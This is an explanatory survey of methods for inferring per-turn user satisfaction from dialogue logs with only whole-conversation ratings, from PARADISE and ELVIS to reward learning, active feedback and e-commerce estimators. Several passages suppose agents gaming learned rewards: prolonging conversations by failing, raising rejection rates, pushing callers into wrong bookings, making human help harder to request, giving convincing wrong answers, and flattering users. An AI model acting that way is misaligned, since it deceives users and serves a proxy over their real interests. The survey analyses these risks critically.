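# Inferring user satisfaction from dialogue logs without turn-level labels

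## What a dialogue log records and what has to be inferred

A dialogue system is a program that people talk or type to, such as a telephone booking line, a voice assistant, a customer-service bot or a general chatbot. The company that runs one usually keeps a log of the conversations. Since the 1990s researchers have tried to work out from such logs which of the system's replies satisfied users. A company could use this information to retrain the system to give better replies. But users seldom rate individual replies, and usually give at most one rating for the whole conversation.

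An invented booking shows the difference between what a log records and what has to be inferred. A user asks a hotel assistant for a quiet double room for two nights from Friday. The assistant asks for a price limit, and the user gives one. The assistant then offers a room for Friday night only. The user writes "No, two nights", the assistant apologises and offers the same room until Sunday, and the user answers "Fine, book it". The assistant sends a confirmation number. The user then clicks 3 on a rating scale from 1 to 5 and leaves.

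The log records the text and time of every message, the reservation, and the rating of 3, but not the reason for the rating. Perhaps the misread dates lowered it by two points. Perhaps the user forgave that mistake but resented the question about price, or found the room expensive, or gives a 3 to anything that merely works. Even the word "Fine" could express either contentment or weariness.

### Terms and notation

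Li, Park and colleagues (2021), in *DEUS*, a study of digital assistants, write a dialogue as a sequence of states and actions, and their notation suits the other cases too. The state $s_t$ is everything said up to the moment when the system must reply for the $t$-th time. The action $a_t$ is the reply. Together they make one turn. In the booking, $s_2$ contains the request, the question about price and the user's answer to it, and $a_2$ is the offer of a single night. A dialogue of $T$ turns is a trajectory:

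$$\tau = (s_1, a_1, s_2, a_2, \dots, s_T, a_T)$$

What counts as an action depends on the system. The booking agent that Li and colleagues trained picked from 300 templates, such as a request for a date and a type of food, while a modern chatbot writes free-form text. A system picks its replies according to its policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, which gives the probability of reply $a$ in state $s$. A system that acts on a policy is called an agent.

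The turn reward $f(s_t, a_t)$ measures how much a reply raised or lowered the user's satisfaction. The satisfaction function $f$ depends on the state as well as the reply, because an offer of a room until Sunday is welcome after "two nights" and maddening after "Friday only". The sum of the turn rewards over one dialogue is the return. The dialogue-level label $R$ is the single value that the company observes for the whole conversation. It is 3 in the booking dialogue, and in other logs it may be +1 for a completed task and −1 for a failed one. An estimate of $f$ made from logs is written $\hat f$, and is called a recovered reward once someone trains an agent on it.

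### Why labels for single replies are scarce

An obvious way to get turn-level labels is to ask the user after every reply. In *Turn-Level User Satisfaction Estimation in E-commerce Customer Service*, Liang, Takanobu and colleagues (2021) ruled this out for a commercial shopping service because the questions would spoil the experience, and Li and colleagues make the same point about digital assistants. Many products settle for thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply.

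Few users press feedback buttons. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) followed 372 developers using a coding assistant at Google for nine weeks. Of about 36,000 turns, roughly 200 (0.6%) received a thumb up or down, which Nam and colleagues attribute to a lack of motive to interrupt one's work. The figure in *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) is lower still, at 65 clicks on "dislike" in 40,000 sessions with a large Chinese assistant. In the same sessions, rules checked by a language model flagged 10,337 cases of a user repeating a query and 4,773 of a user rephrasing one. People repeat themselves for more than one reason, but probably more than 65 of those users were displeased.

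Satisfied users leave even less evidence in the log. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) puts positive feedback at 1.25% of user messages and attributes the low figure to users ending the conversation once they are satisfied. Users who give up also end the conversation, so the two cases can look identical in a log.

A company can instead pay outsiders to read the log and grade it. Researchers often do this. For example, *Simulating User Satisfaction for the Evaluation of Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021) added satisfaction labels to conversations from five existing collections. But such grades may not match the users' own. In *Online vs Offline* (2024), Svikhnushina and Pu had new readers rate dialogues that the participants had already rated, all with chatbots designed for empathetic conversation. The two sets of ratings correlated at only 0.32 for individual dialogues.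 The correlation was 0.97 for averages over whole systems, though the study covered only four chatbots. Readers could apparently tell a good chatbot from a bad one but were poor at judging how a particular conversation had felt, which is what turn-level labels require.

Readers also disagree with one another. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues, 2026) reports on 200 conversations about films, each scored by about five readers. For satisfaction, the reliability of a single reader was 0.30, meaning that 30% of the variation in scores came from differences between the dialogues and the rest from the readers and noise. Averaging five readers' scores raised the reliability to 0.69. The readers scored 18 qualities separately, but their scores for many of these, including trust and satisfaction, reflected one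 general impression.

An outside judge lacks some of the user's knowledge as well as the user's feelings. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer on someone's behalf, a language model plays the user and has access to everything that user needs from the agent. Its ratings separated successful from failed work better than an outside judge's ratings did.

Language models now do much of the work of judging user satisfaction from logs, with mixed results. In *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used a rare dataset in which 90 users rated 6,474 turns of their own conversations. Scores from generic AI judges had correlations of 0.13 to 0.21 with the users' ratings. The correlation rose to 0.36 for a judge that also received a summary of how the same user had scored earlier conversations, which suggests that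 users apply the rating scale differently. These judges all ran on a small model, and a stronger one did somewhat better on a subset of the users. Hong and colleagues tested 26 larger models on equal numbers of replies that users had received well and badly. The best model correctly identified 89% of the good replies and 62% of the bad ones, and all 26 were biased towards classifying users as satisfied.

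Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, gave a strong AI judge pairs of revised replies in which only one reply fixed the user's complaint. For complaints from real conversations, the judge picked the correct reply in 34% of cases when a large model wrote the revisions and 54% when a small model did. These percentages are uncertain because a separate AI check determined which replies counted as fixed, and its results agreed only weakly with those of human annotators on real conversations. For errors the researchers had planted, where the check was reliable, the judge was correct in 55% and 81% of cases, respectively.

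*Joint Turn and Dialogue level User Satisfaction Estimation on Multi-Domain Conversations* (2020), however, reports that trained annotators' ratings of dialogues with Amazon's voice assistant Alexa correlated with users' own turn ratings at 0.8 or more. This is most likely because requests to a voice assistant tend to be short and definite, so a reader can see whether the reply met them, whereas nobody can tell from a transcript whether a lonely person felt comforted. Even where annotation works, Liang and colleagues object that it costs too much for the volume of conversations a large shop handles.

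### From logs to a retrained agent

The cases follow the same three steps. The company first collects logs from a deployed agent, with whatever labels exist. Researchers then estimate a satisfaction function $\hat f$ from those logs. Finally, they retrain the agent so that its replies score highly on $\hat f$. Some projects stop early. Liang and colleagues wanted turn scores so they could pass the unhappiest customers to human staff during the conversation, and they left retraining for later work. Li and colleagues completed all three steps with simulated users.

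The usual means of retraining is reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from scores instead of from examples of correct behaviour. The agent holds a great many dialogues, with real people or with a program that imitates them, and receives a reward after each reply. Training then makes the replies that led to high returns more probable. In symbols, the aim is a policy that maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \hat f(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

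the average return over the dialogues that the policy itself produces.

The sum matters because a reply can affect later rewards. Suppose that checking the number of nights irritates the user slightly, which lowers the next reward by 0.5, but prevents a wrong offer that would lower a later reward by 2. An agent that considers only its next reward skips the question, even though asking it would give a higher return.

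The agent raises $\hat f$, which is only an estimate, so the user benefits only as far as the estimate is right. In the booking, the apology and the corrected offer came in the same reply. If $\hat f$ is higher because of the apology, the retrained agent will apologise even where nothing has gone wrong. It will then produce dialogues unlike any in the log, where $\hat f$ is a guess. The log's coverage is how well it includes the replies a retrained agent would give, and poor coverage makes such errors hard to notice before they affect real users.

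### One rating, many splits

Working out how much each turn contributed to the outcome is the problem of credit assignment. It is hard even in miniature. Take a dialogue of two turns, an offer and a confirmation, which the user rates 3, and assume that the rating is the sum of the turn rewards:

$$f(s_1, a_1) + f(s_2, a_2) = R = 3$$

The offer may have contributed 1 to the rating of 3 and the confirmation 2, or the offer may have contributed all 3 and the confirmation nothing. The offer may also have delighted the user, contributing 5, and the confirmation done damage, contributing −2. All three splits fit the rating exactly, as does any pair $c$ and $3 - c$.

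The two splits have opposite implications for retraining. If the split is 1 + 2, the confirmation is the better reply and the agent should keep it, but if it is 5 − 2, the agent should replace it. More dialogues help when the same replies appear in different combinations, although even a very large log can fit several splits.

Every method therefore adds an assumption that the ratings do not supply. A researcher may assume that similar replies in similar states deserve similar scores, that each reply uses up some of the user's limited patience, or that the user's next message shows what they thought of the last reply. Treating the rating as a sum of turn scores is also an assumption. Wang and colleagues point out that a few key turns may dominate the whole experience. If a user judges a conversation by its worst moment, the rating is a minimum, which a sum cannot reproduce. A good fit to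 the dialogue-level labels does not show which assumption is right. That requires evidence from outside the labels, such as a small sample of turns that the users themselves have rated.

### Satisfaction, success, engagement and benefit

Even if a conversation-level label is split correctly across turns, the resulting scores only reflect what the label measured. That may be satisfaction, meaning how pleased the user is with the conversation or a reply. Logs more often contain a measure of something else, which researchers sometimes use as a proxy for satisfaction.

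Task success is the most common substitute for user satisfaction. *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) counts a booking dialogue as successful if the system gives the requested information, finds a place that meets the user's constraints and completes any booking the user needs. Clumsy replies do not count against it, so a fully successful dialogue can still get a satisfaction rating of 3. Nam and colleagues note that a user may also be happy with a plausible answer that is subtly wrong, or annoyed by a correct one that they do not understand.

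Engagement is how much and how often people use the system, which a log records automatically. It is an unreliable guide to satisfaction. In the Google data, conversations in which developers sounded unhappy lasted about ten turns, compared with six for happy ones and four for neutral ones, so an agent trained to prolong conversations could do so by failing. Developers' earlier mood was only weakly correlated (0.15) with whether they came back in later weeks. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) acknowledges that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. The company does track whether people return each day, week or month as a sign of usefulness, but people could also return out of habit.

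Long-term benefit is how a conversation helps the user afterwards. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give examples such as less regret, progress towards a goal and more accurate beliefs, days or weeks later. They argue that because these outcomes arrive late and few companies measure them, training relies instead on plentiful signals, such as approval in the moment.

Two sets of experiments support the worry that users can be satisfied with a conversation that does not benefit them. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Of those who discussed a personal matter with OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% followed its advice, but their well-being did not improve as a result. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues,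 2026), a single conversation with an AI that flatters and agrees too readily left people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict with someone else.

No method of dividing a dialogue's overall rating among its turns can reveal a benefit or harm that came after the log ended. In the booking example, the user asked for a quiet room and gave a rating of 3 before sleeping in it. The company would have to ask again on Monday, after the stay, to learn whether the room was quiet.

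## Spoken dialogue systems and formulas fitted to whole-dialogue ratings

By the late 1990s, telephone systems that understood speech were reading out train times and emails. Their designers had to choose between styles of conversation. For example, one train-timetable agent checked every detail with the caller before moving on, while another continued unless the caller objected. The first got more enquiries right, but its calls were about twice as long, and designers could not tell whether accuracy or call length mattered more to callers.

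Walker, Litman and colleagues (1997), in *PARADISE*, proposed using callers' own ratings to settle trade-offs between task success and the effort a call takes. Callers rate whole calls, and a regression estimates how much of the rating is associated with each factor.

### How PARADISE works

Each caller receives a task, such as finding an evening train from Turin to Milan, so the researchers know the correct answer in advance. After the call they compare the details that the caller and the agent exchanged with the correct ones. Task success is the kappa coefficient,

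$$\kappa = \frac{P(A) - P(E)}{1 - P(E)},$$

where $P(A)$ is the share of details that match and $P(E)$ is the share that would match by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. The correction for chance makes an easy task with few possible answers comparable with a harder one.

The researchers also count the costs of each call, such as its number of utterances or the number of "repair" utterances spent on clearing up misunderstandings. Since these measures have different units, each is normalised by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, an operation written $\mathcal{N}$. Linear regression then finds the weights that bring a weighted sum as close as possible to the callers' ratings:

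$$\text{Performance} = \alpha\,\mathcal{N}(\kappa) - \sum_i w_i\,\mathcal{N}(c_i)$$

Here $c_i$ are the costs, and $\alpha$ and $w_i$ are the weights.

Walker and colleagues illustrated the method with invented data for 16 callers, eight for each timetable agent, with ratings from 1 to 6. The number of utterances dropped out of the formula, partly because it rose and fell with the number of repairs (a correlation of 0.91). Two terms remained:

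$$\text{Performance} = 0.40\,\mathcal{N}(\kappa) - 0.78\,\mathcal{N}(\text{repairs})$$

Caller 5 completed the task perfectly ($\kappa = 1$) with 10 repair utterances. Across the 16 calls, $\kappa$ averages 0.75 and repairs average 18.5. For this call, the normalised values are 0.73 for $\kappa$ and −0.69 for repairs. The call's performance score is therefore 0.40 × 0.73 + 0.78 × 0.69 = 0.83. Multiplying this by the standard deviation of the ratings (1.84) and adding their mean (2.75) gives a predicted rating of 4.3. The same arithmetic gives the other two rows below.

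| Caller | $\kappa$ | Repair utterances | Performance | Predicted rating | Actual rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 | 10 | 0.83 | 4.3 | 4 |
| 11 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 1.43 | 5.4 | 6 |
| 8 | 0.19 | 30 | −1.37 | 0.2 | 1 |

The formula accounts for 92% of the variation in these invented ratings. It gives the agent that skips the checks a higher average score (0.44 versus −0.44) because that agent's calls needed fewer repairs. With only 16 callers, the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

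Walker and colleagues also applied the weights to parts of a call, an early way of scoring less than a whole dialogue. For the part where an agent corrects a misheard departure city, the formula gave the first agent's approach −0.28 and the second's 0.45. This method assumes that whatever predicts the rating of a whole call also predicts satisfaction with part of it. The researchers thought the assumption reasonable but wrote that it needed testing.

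### How well the formulas predicted ratings

Real callers were less predictable. Walker (2000), in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection*, fitted a formula to 219 calls in which 73 people used ELVIS, a system that reads email over the phone. After each call they answered a survey about matters such as the pace of the conversation and whether ELVIS had understood them. The answers added up to a satisfaction score between 8 and 40. The resulting formula was

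$$\text{Performance} = 0.27\,\text{Comp} + 0.54\,\text{MRS} - 0.09\,\text{BargeIn\%} + 0.15\,\text{Rejection\%},$$

with every term normalised. Comp records whether callers believed they had completed the task, and MRS measures how well the system recognised their speech. BargeIn% is the rate at which callers interrupted, and Rejection% is the rate at which the system told them it had not understood.

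This formula explained 39% of the variation in satisfaction between calls, leaving more than half unexplained. Formulas fitted to 90% of the calls explained 38% of the variation in the remaining 10%.

The last weight is also odd because, taken literally, it means that callers were happier when ELVIS failed to understand them more often. More likely, the recognition score already accounts for rejections, and the extra term corrects for the overlap. This does no harm when the formula is used for prediction, but an agent trained to maximize the formula would be rewarded for raising its rejection rate if it could do so without lowering the recognition score.

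A follow-up study used 544 calls to ELVIS and two other telephone systems to test whether the formulas could predict ratings for other systems and other users. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (Deriu, Rodrigo and colleagues, 2019) reports that a formula fitted to ELVIS calls explained 55% of the variation in ratings for a train-timetable system and 36% for a voice-dialling and messaging system. But a formula fitted to novices explained only 4% of the variation among experienced users of the messaging system, presumably because experienced users have learned to avoid many of the problems that lower a novice's rating.

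The follow-up paper, *Towards developing general models of usability with PARADISE*, concludes that the models generalise well across the three systems. Nine years later, in *A Closer Look at Quality Judgments of Spoken Dialog Systems*, Engelbrecht, Hartard and colleagues (2009) wrote that nobody had found a common model for different systems and users. Both statements fit the numbers, since the formulas transferred tolerably between similar systems but hardly at all from beginners to experts. The poor transfer from beginners to experts is more worrying for a company that wants to use one formula for years, because its users gain experience.

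### From evaluation formula to reward

Once the weights are known, the formula can score new calls without a survey. Walker used it this way to provide the reward for retraining ELVIS. During the 219 calls, ELVIS had chosen at random whether to lead the conversation or let the caller lead, which of three ways to summarise a mail folder, and which of three ways to read out messages. Each call received its formula score as a reward at the end, and the earlier turns received no reward.

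To find out which choices had led to good endings, Walker worked backwards from the final scores. The value $U$ of making choice $a$ in state $s$ is

$$U(a, s) = \sum_{s'} M^{a}_{ss'} \max_{a'} U(a', s'),$$

where $M^{a}_{ss'}$ is the share of logged cases in which choice $a$ led from state $s$ to state $s'$. In words, a choice is worth the average value of the states it led to, assuming the best choices from then on. This is a form of credit assignment that never splits an individual rating. It compares many calls that differ in one choice, and the random choices make the comparison fair. An ordinary log from a system that always does the same thing would not support it.

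The retrained ELVIS led the conversation and read out the first matching message without asking. Six new callers made 18 calls to it, and average satisfaction was 31.7, compared with 27.5 in the training calls ($p = 0.047$). The calls were also longer, averaging 369 seconds against 312, but the agent was not penalized for this because the formula had no term for length. The system in the training calls made its choices at random, which is easy to improve on. Training calls in which ELVIS led already averaged 28.9, so the simple decision to have it lead may account for part of the improvement.

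The choice of reward still mattered because a reward for task completion alone would have shown no difference between the strategies. Walker notes that callers could complete their tasks with any of them.

### Larsen's objection to the linear form

Lars Bo Larsen objected in 2003 that neither theory nor experiment justified treating performance as a linear function of task completion and dialogue costs. El Asri, Laroche and Pietquin (2012), in *Reward Function Learning for Dialogue Management*, cite this objection as one reason for seeking another method. A linear formula lowers the predicted rating by the same amount for every additional repair, whether it is the first or the thirtieth and whether or not the caller gets a train. Callers may forgive one misunderstanding and lose patience at the third. The formula can also predict ratings outside the scale, such as the 0.2 for caller 8 above.

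PARADISE's inventors had anticipated part of Larsen's objection. They assumed a sum of terms because success and the various costs seemed to affect satisfaction independently, but they allowed that later data might require a different form. Walker, Kamm and Boland (2000), in *Developing and Testing General Models of Spoken Dialogue System Peformance*, compared linear models with tree-based ones, which can represent interactions between these factors. Hajdinjak and Mihelič (2006) found other problems with how people applied the method, including the choice of predictors and of the satisfaction measure. Larsen's objection matters most when the formula is used as a reward, because the retrained agent's calls may fall outside the range of the data used to fit it.

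However, a better curve would not help if satisfaction is a poor guide to quality. In *Accuracy and Satisfaction in Multi-Turn LLM Dialogues for NFR Assessment*, Pourghasemi Fatideh, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) fitted a PARADISE formula to 32 dialogues in which programmers used GitHub's Copilot assistant to check whether a medical-records program met requirements taken from US health-privacy rules. The programmers agreed with over 90% of the assistant's assessments, but its verdicts scored only 0.38 against expert answers on F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1.

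Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues found that shorter replies and more initiative from the assistant predicted higher satisfaction. Task success was the last predictor removed from their formula ($p = 0.13$), and it might have stayed in with a larger sample. They still warn against training an agent on the formula, because they expect this to produce more convincing wrong answers.

### Rewards for single steps from scored calls

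PARADISE measures task success with kappa, which requires a correct answer for every call. A company doesn't have these answers when people call with their own requests. El Asri and colleagues therefore left out task success and explained each score by the states the call had passed through. Their test system booked technicians' visits for people with faulty landlines. At each of eight decision points, it chose a neutral, calm or dynamic speaking style.

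They first sorted the moments of a call into a few summary states, such as "proposing a date" or "no appointment after 13 or more turns". Each kind of move $i$ from one summary state to the next has an unknown reward $w_i$. A dialogue $D$ is then represented by one number for each kind of move,

$$\Phi_i(D) = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \phi_i(t),$$

where $\phi_i(t)$ is 1 if move $i$ happens at time $t$ and 0 otherwise. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later moves count for less. The return of the dialogue is $\sum_i w_i \Phi_i(D)$, and the method picks the rewards that bring the returns closest to the scores $P_D$:

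$$\min_{w} \sum_{D} \left(\sum_i w_i \Phi_i(D) - P_D\right)^2$$

El Asri and colleagues call this method distance minimisation. It is related to inverse reinforcement learning, but it learns from scores rather than from an expert's behaviour.

An invented pair of calls shows what the regression can and cannot recover. Let $\gamma$ be 0.9. In the first call the system proposes a date and books it, and the caller gives a score of 0.8, so moving from proposal to booking is worth 0.8. In the second call the caller refuses the first date, the system goes back to proposing, and the next date is booked. This caller gives 0.4. The rewards must then satisfy

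$$w_{\text{refused}} + 0.9\,w_{\text{back}} + 0.81 \times 0.8 = 0.4,$$

which means that $w_{\text{refused}} + 0.9\,w_{\text{back}}$ is about −0.25. If every refusal leads back to a new proposal, no number of further calls can separate the two rewards.

The real log contained moves that always occurred together in this way. El Asri and colleagues handled them by adding a penalty on large weights, known as Tikhonov regularisation. With a very small penalty, the rewards in the example come out at about −0.14 and −0.12. The penalty, rather than the ratings, determines how the negative reward is divided between the moves.

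Their second method, reward shaping, estimates the value $V(s)$ of each summary state, which is roughly the score that calls passing through it tend to receive. A move from $s$ to $s'$ then earns $\gamma V(s') - V(s)$, which rewards the system for reaching higher-value states. Adding up these rewards over a call, together with a starting bonus of $V(s_0)$, cancels the intermediate values and leaves only the value of the final state, discounted for the length of the call. Two calls of equal length that end in the same state therefore have the same return, even if one was more irritating in the middle.

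El Asri and colleagues fitted both methods to 540 calls that users had scored between −1 and 1, and tested them on another 200. The returns differed from the users' scores by an average of 0.29 with distance minimisation and 0.31 with reward shaping. These errors are hard to judge without knowing the error of a constant guess. When the researchers replaced the users' scores with an artificial score computed from task completion, time-outs, recognition failures and length, the errors fell to 0.07 and 0.03 respectively. Both methods thus work well when the summary states contain what determines the score, but real users evidently also cared about things not in those states.

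Some callers accepted a different appointment from the one they had planned and gave the call a very low score. The system recorded only that it had made a booking, not whether it was the right one, so both methods gave these calls high returns. El Asri and colleagues left retraining for later work, but an agent trained to maximise either reward would have been rewarded for pushing callers into any free slot. Calls in which the user hung up also caused problems until the researchers gave them a separate state. That works for a booking line, where hanging up usually means failure, but not for a service where satisfied callers hang up too.

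Rewards inferred from scored dialogues later served as an upper benchmark for the Interactive System Optimizer, which has to manage without ratings.

### Success predictors that ask only when unsure

A group at the University of Cambridge tried to predict success directly. Its telephone system recommended restaurants from a list of about 150, and its reward was simple:

$$R = 20 \times \mathbb{1}_{\text{success}} - N$$

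A successful call scores 20 points minus one for each of its $N$ turns, so a success in six turns scores 14. The designers chose these numbers by hand, and only the estimate of whether a call had succeeded was learned.

Even paid callers with set tasks often forgot part of the task, such as asking for the address, and then reported that they had found everything they wanted. The group had previously trained only on calls where the caller's report agreed with the task sheet, and discarded many others.

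In *Learning from Real Users* (2015), Su, Vandyke and colleagues trained a neural network to judge success from the conversation alone. The training calls came from a simulated user that stated every part of a goal known to the researchers. After training on 18,000 simulated calls, the network classified over 93% of test calls correctly. The network then supplied the reward while the agent learned from 500 calls with paid callers. The older method needed about 850 calls to obtain 500 usable ones.

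In a separate test, callers reported success in 89.5% of calls with the network-trained agents and 84.9% with the others. The standard errors were about two points each, so the safest conclusion is that the network-trained agents were at least as good. But this approach requires a realistic simulated user, which takes a lot of work to build.

Su, Gašić and colleagues (2016), in *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, removed that requirement by asking some, but not all, real callers for ratings. A first network compresses each call into 64 numbers. It was trained, without ratings, to reconstruct 8,565 earlier calls from their compressed forms. Calls that unfold in similar ways get similar numbers.

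A Gaussian process then estimates the probability of success. This statistical model assumes that similar calls have similar outcomes, and it becomes less certain the further a new call lies from those it has seen. It also allows for mistakes in callers' answers. For each call the model gives a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ for an underlying success score, which it converts into a probability:

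$$p(\text{success}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1 + \sigma^2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Suppose $\mu$ is 1.5. If the model has been trained on many similar calls and $\sigma^2$ is only 0.1, the probability is 0.92. If the call is unfamiliar and $\sigma^2$ is 3, the probability drops to 0.77. After a starting phase in which it asked more often, the system asked the caller only when the probability was between 0.15 and 0.85. It would therefore ask about the unfamiliar call and count the familiar one as a success.

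Su and colleagues trained three agents this way, each on 850 calls. The system asked for feedback about 150 times per agent, compared with 850 times for a system that relies on callers' ratings. The table shows the share of calls that callers judged successful, with standard errors.

| Source of the success label | Calls 400–500 | Calls 500–850 |
|---|---|---|
| Caller and task sheet agree | 85.0% ± 2.1 | – |
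| Network trained on simulated calls | 89.0% ± 1.8 | – |
| Caller's answer after every call | 90.7% ± 1.7 | 87.1% ± 1.0 |
| Gaussian process, asking when unsure | 91.7% ± 1.6 | 90.9% ± 0.9 |

The last three methods did not differ significantly up to call 500. After that, the agents that asked less did significantly better than those that used every answer, probably because the model reduced the effect of careless replies.

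The model was much better at recognising success than failure. In the 2,096 calls where the system did not ask the caller for feedback, the model identified nearly all the successes but only 52% of the 204 failures, so the agent received full reward for roughly 100 failed calls. Su and colleagues attribute this to the agent's improvement, which left fewer and fewer failures to train the model on. The 0.15 to 0.85 rule does not catch these errors, because the system asks for feedback only when the model is uncertain.

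Callers judged only whether they had found all the information they were looking for. *Domain-independent User Satisfaction Reward Estimation for Dialogue Policy Learning* (Ultes, Budzianowski and colleagues, 2017) reproduces a successful call with an agent trained on the Cambridge reward. The caller asks for expensive European food, but the agent repeats its greeting and then asks for the price range three times before naming a restaurant. Ultes and colleagues replaced the success label with an estimate of Interaction Quality, a rating that experts give to each exchange, and the retrained agent repeated itself less.

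## Customer service and voice assistants, and how inferred turn scores can be checked

The PARADISE paper does not test its scores for parts of a call. One way to test such scores is to have people rate individual turns, keep those ratings out of the training data, and compare them with the inferred scores.

### An e-commerce estimator trained on session labels

Liang and colleagues worked with a commercial shopping assistant that handles things like refunds and receipts. To decide which customers to pass to human staff, they needed a score that rises and falls during the conversation, but the log had only one label per session, satisfied or dissatisfied.

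Their estimator processes one turn at a time, meaning a customer's message and the reply to it. Its inputs are the text, the turn's position in the session, the customer's detected intent, how often other customers had asked the same question that month, and whether the customer typed or clicked a button. A recurrent neural network, which carries a summary of the conversation forward from turn to turn, then produces an increment $\Delta_t$. The running score is the sum of the increments so far:

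$$S_t = \sum_{k=1}^{t} \Delta_k$$

Reinforcement learning trains only the estimator and leaves the shopping assistant unchanged. At each turn, the estimator's action is to draw an increment at random from a bell curve around the network's output. Each round of training compares one satisfied session with one dissatisfied session. If the satisfied session has the higher final score, the estimator receives a reward of +1 at the end of both sessions. Otherwise it receives −1. All other steps earn 0. Training makes the increments from correct comparisons more likely and those from wrong comparisons less likely.

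Liang and colleagues publish the increments for two sessions. In the satisfied one, a customer clicks through help articles about a seller who refuses a refund. The increments are −0.176, 0.375, 0.522 and 0.365, totaling 1.086. In the dissatisfied one, the customer selects an order (−0.176), asks why a quick refund is not available and gets a help article (0.250), then twice asks for a human and gets stock replies (−0.861 and −0.598). The total is −1.385, so comparing these two sessions would give +1.

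Swapping the second and third increments of the dissatisfied session would leave its total at −1.385 and the reward at +1, so the session labels do not determine which turn is blamed for the dissatisfaction. The estimator assigns the blame by applying the same network to every session, so turns with similar histories get similar increments.

In this case the penalty seems to fall one turn late. Liang and colleagues note that asking for a human usually means the customer disliked the previous reply, yet that reply has a positive score. This matters little if the shop only wants to know which customers to help, because the running score drops as soon as a customer asks for a human. But an assistant retrained to maximise the score of each reply separately would learn to keep sending the article. An assistant that maximised the sum of the scores would take the later penalty into account, though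 it could also avoid the penalty by making human help harder to request.

The data consisted of 1,294 sessions, 840 satisfied and 454 dissatisfied, with 15% set aside for testing. Accuracy was measured by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen satisfied session scores higher than a randomly chosen dissatisfied one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and the estimator achieved 0.859 on complete sessions. AUC fell to 0.783 without the detected intent and to 0.826 without the text.

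The baselines were DeepFM and ConvSAT, two neural networks trained in the standard way to predict the session label. In one variant, the training data also included every unfinished session, labeled with the complete session's label. The new estimator beat all the baselines, and its lead grew as Liang and colleagues removed more turns from the end of each test session.

All of these tests used session labels. Predicting early how a session will end is useful, but a customer may be content at the third turn of a session that ends badly. Nobody rated the individual turns, so the accuracy of the increments is unknown.

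### A direct test against held-out turn labels

Higashinaka, Minami and colleagues (2010) compared inferred scores with turn labels in *Modeling User Satisfaction Transitions in Dialogues from Overall Ratings*. They used two sets of Japanese text conversations. In one, people chatted with a program about animals, and in the other, people talked to a human whose job was to listen attentively. An annotator rated whole dialogues from 1 to 7 for qualities such as smoothness, and gave the same ratings after individual utterances in a smaller set of dialogues.

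Higashinaka and colleagues labelled each utterance with its function, such as a greeting, a question or an expression of sympathy. For each of the seven overall ratings, they trained a hidden Markov model, a statistical model of the order in which these functions tend to occur. They then combined the models and gave each utterance in a new dialogue the rating of the model that had most probably produced it. An eighth model covered patterns common to all dialogues, and utterances assigned to it took the previous utterance's rating.

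The table shows how often the resulting smoothness ratings exactly matched the annotator's. The last column is for a model trained directly on turn labels.

| Conversations | Random guessing | Inferred from overall ratings | Trained on turn labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a program, about animals | 14.2% | 19.9% | 27.5% |
| With an attentive human listener | 14.3% | 24.3% | 43.9% |

The overall ratings thus contained some information about single turns, though much less than turn labels did. Random guessing is a weak baseline, since always guessing the annotator's most common rating would beat it too. Without the eighth model, the matches fell to 11.1% and 6.9%, below chance. The method worked only when it assumed that some utterances have no effect on satisfaction.

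These conditions were favourable because one annotator supplied both the overall ratings and the turn labels within each set. Inferring turn scores from users' own ratings may be harder. *On Quality Ratings for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Ultes, Schmitt and Minker, 2013) describes an attempt by Hara, Kitaoka and Takeda to derive turn ratings from users' overall scores, which did hardly better than chance. Both attempts date from 2010 and used simple models, so newer methods may do better.

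### Response Quality at Amazon

Amazon's researchers had turn-level judgements from both annotators and users. *Multi-domain Conversation Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (Bodigutla, Polymenakos and Matsoukas, 2019) introduced a scale called Response Quality for conversations with the voice assistant Alexa. Annotators listen to a recording and score each reply from 1 to 5. A reply gets 1 if Alexa misunderstood the request, and 2 if it understood but did nothing useful. A partial answer gets 3, a complete answer with unnecessary information or extra turns gets 4, and a complete and efficient answer gets 5. Annotators also consider what the user does next, such as rephrasing the request or sounding frustrated.

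To test the scale, Bodigutla and colleagues asked eight users to pursue 30 set goals and rate the turns. For half of the goals, the users rated each reply on its own. For the other half, they rated the conversation up to that point, as on the older Interaction Quality scale. Three annotators then rated the turns on each scale.

| Scale | What the rating covers | Turns | Correlation between annotators | Correlation with users' ratings |
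|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response Quality | One reply | 950 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Interaction Quality | The conversation so far | 700 | 0.20 | 0.32 |

Alexa users often switch between tasks, such as playing music and cancelling an appointment. Annotators using Interaction Quality had to decide where one task ended and the next began, and their agreement on this was little better than chance (a kappa of 0.16). Judging one reply at a time avoids the problem. The 0.76 figure is direct evidence that annotators can judge what users think of a reply, but it comes from only eight people pursuing goals the researchers had chosen.

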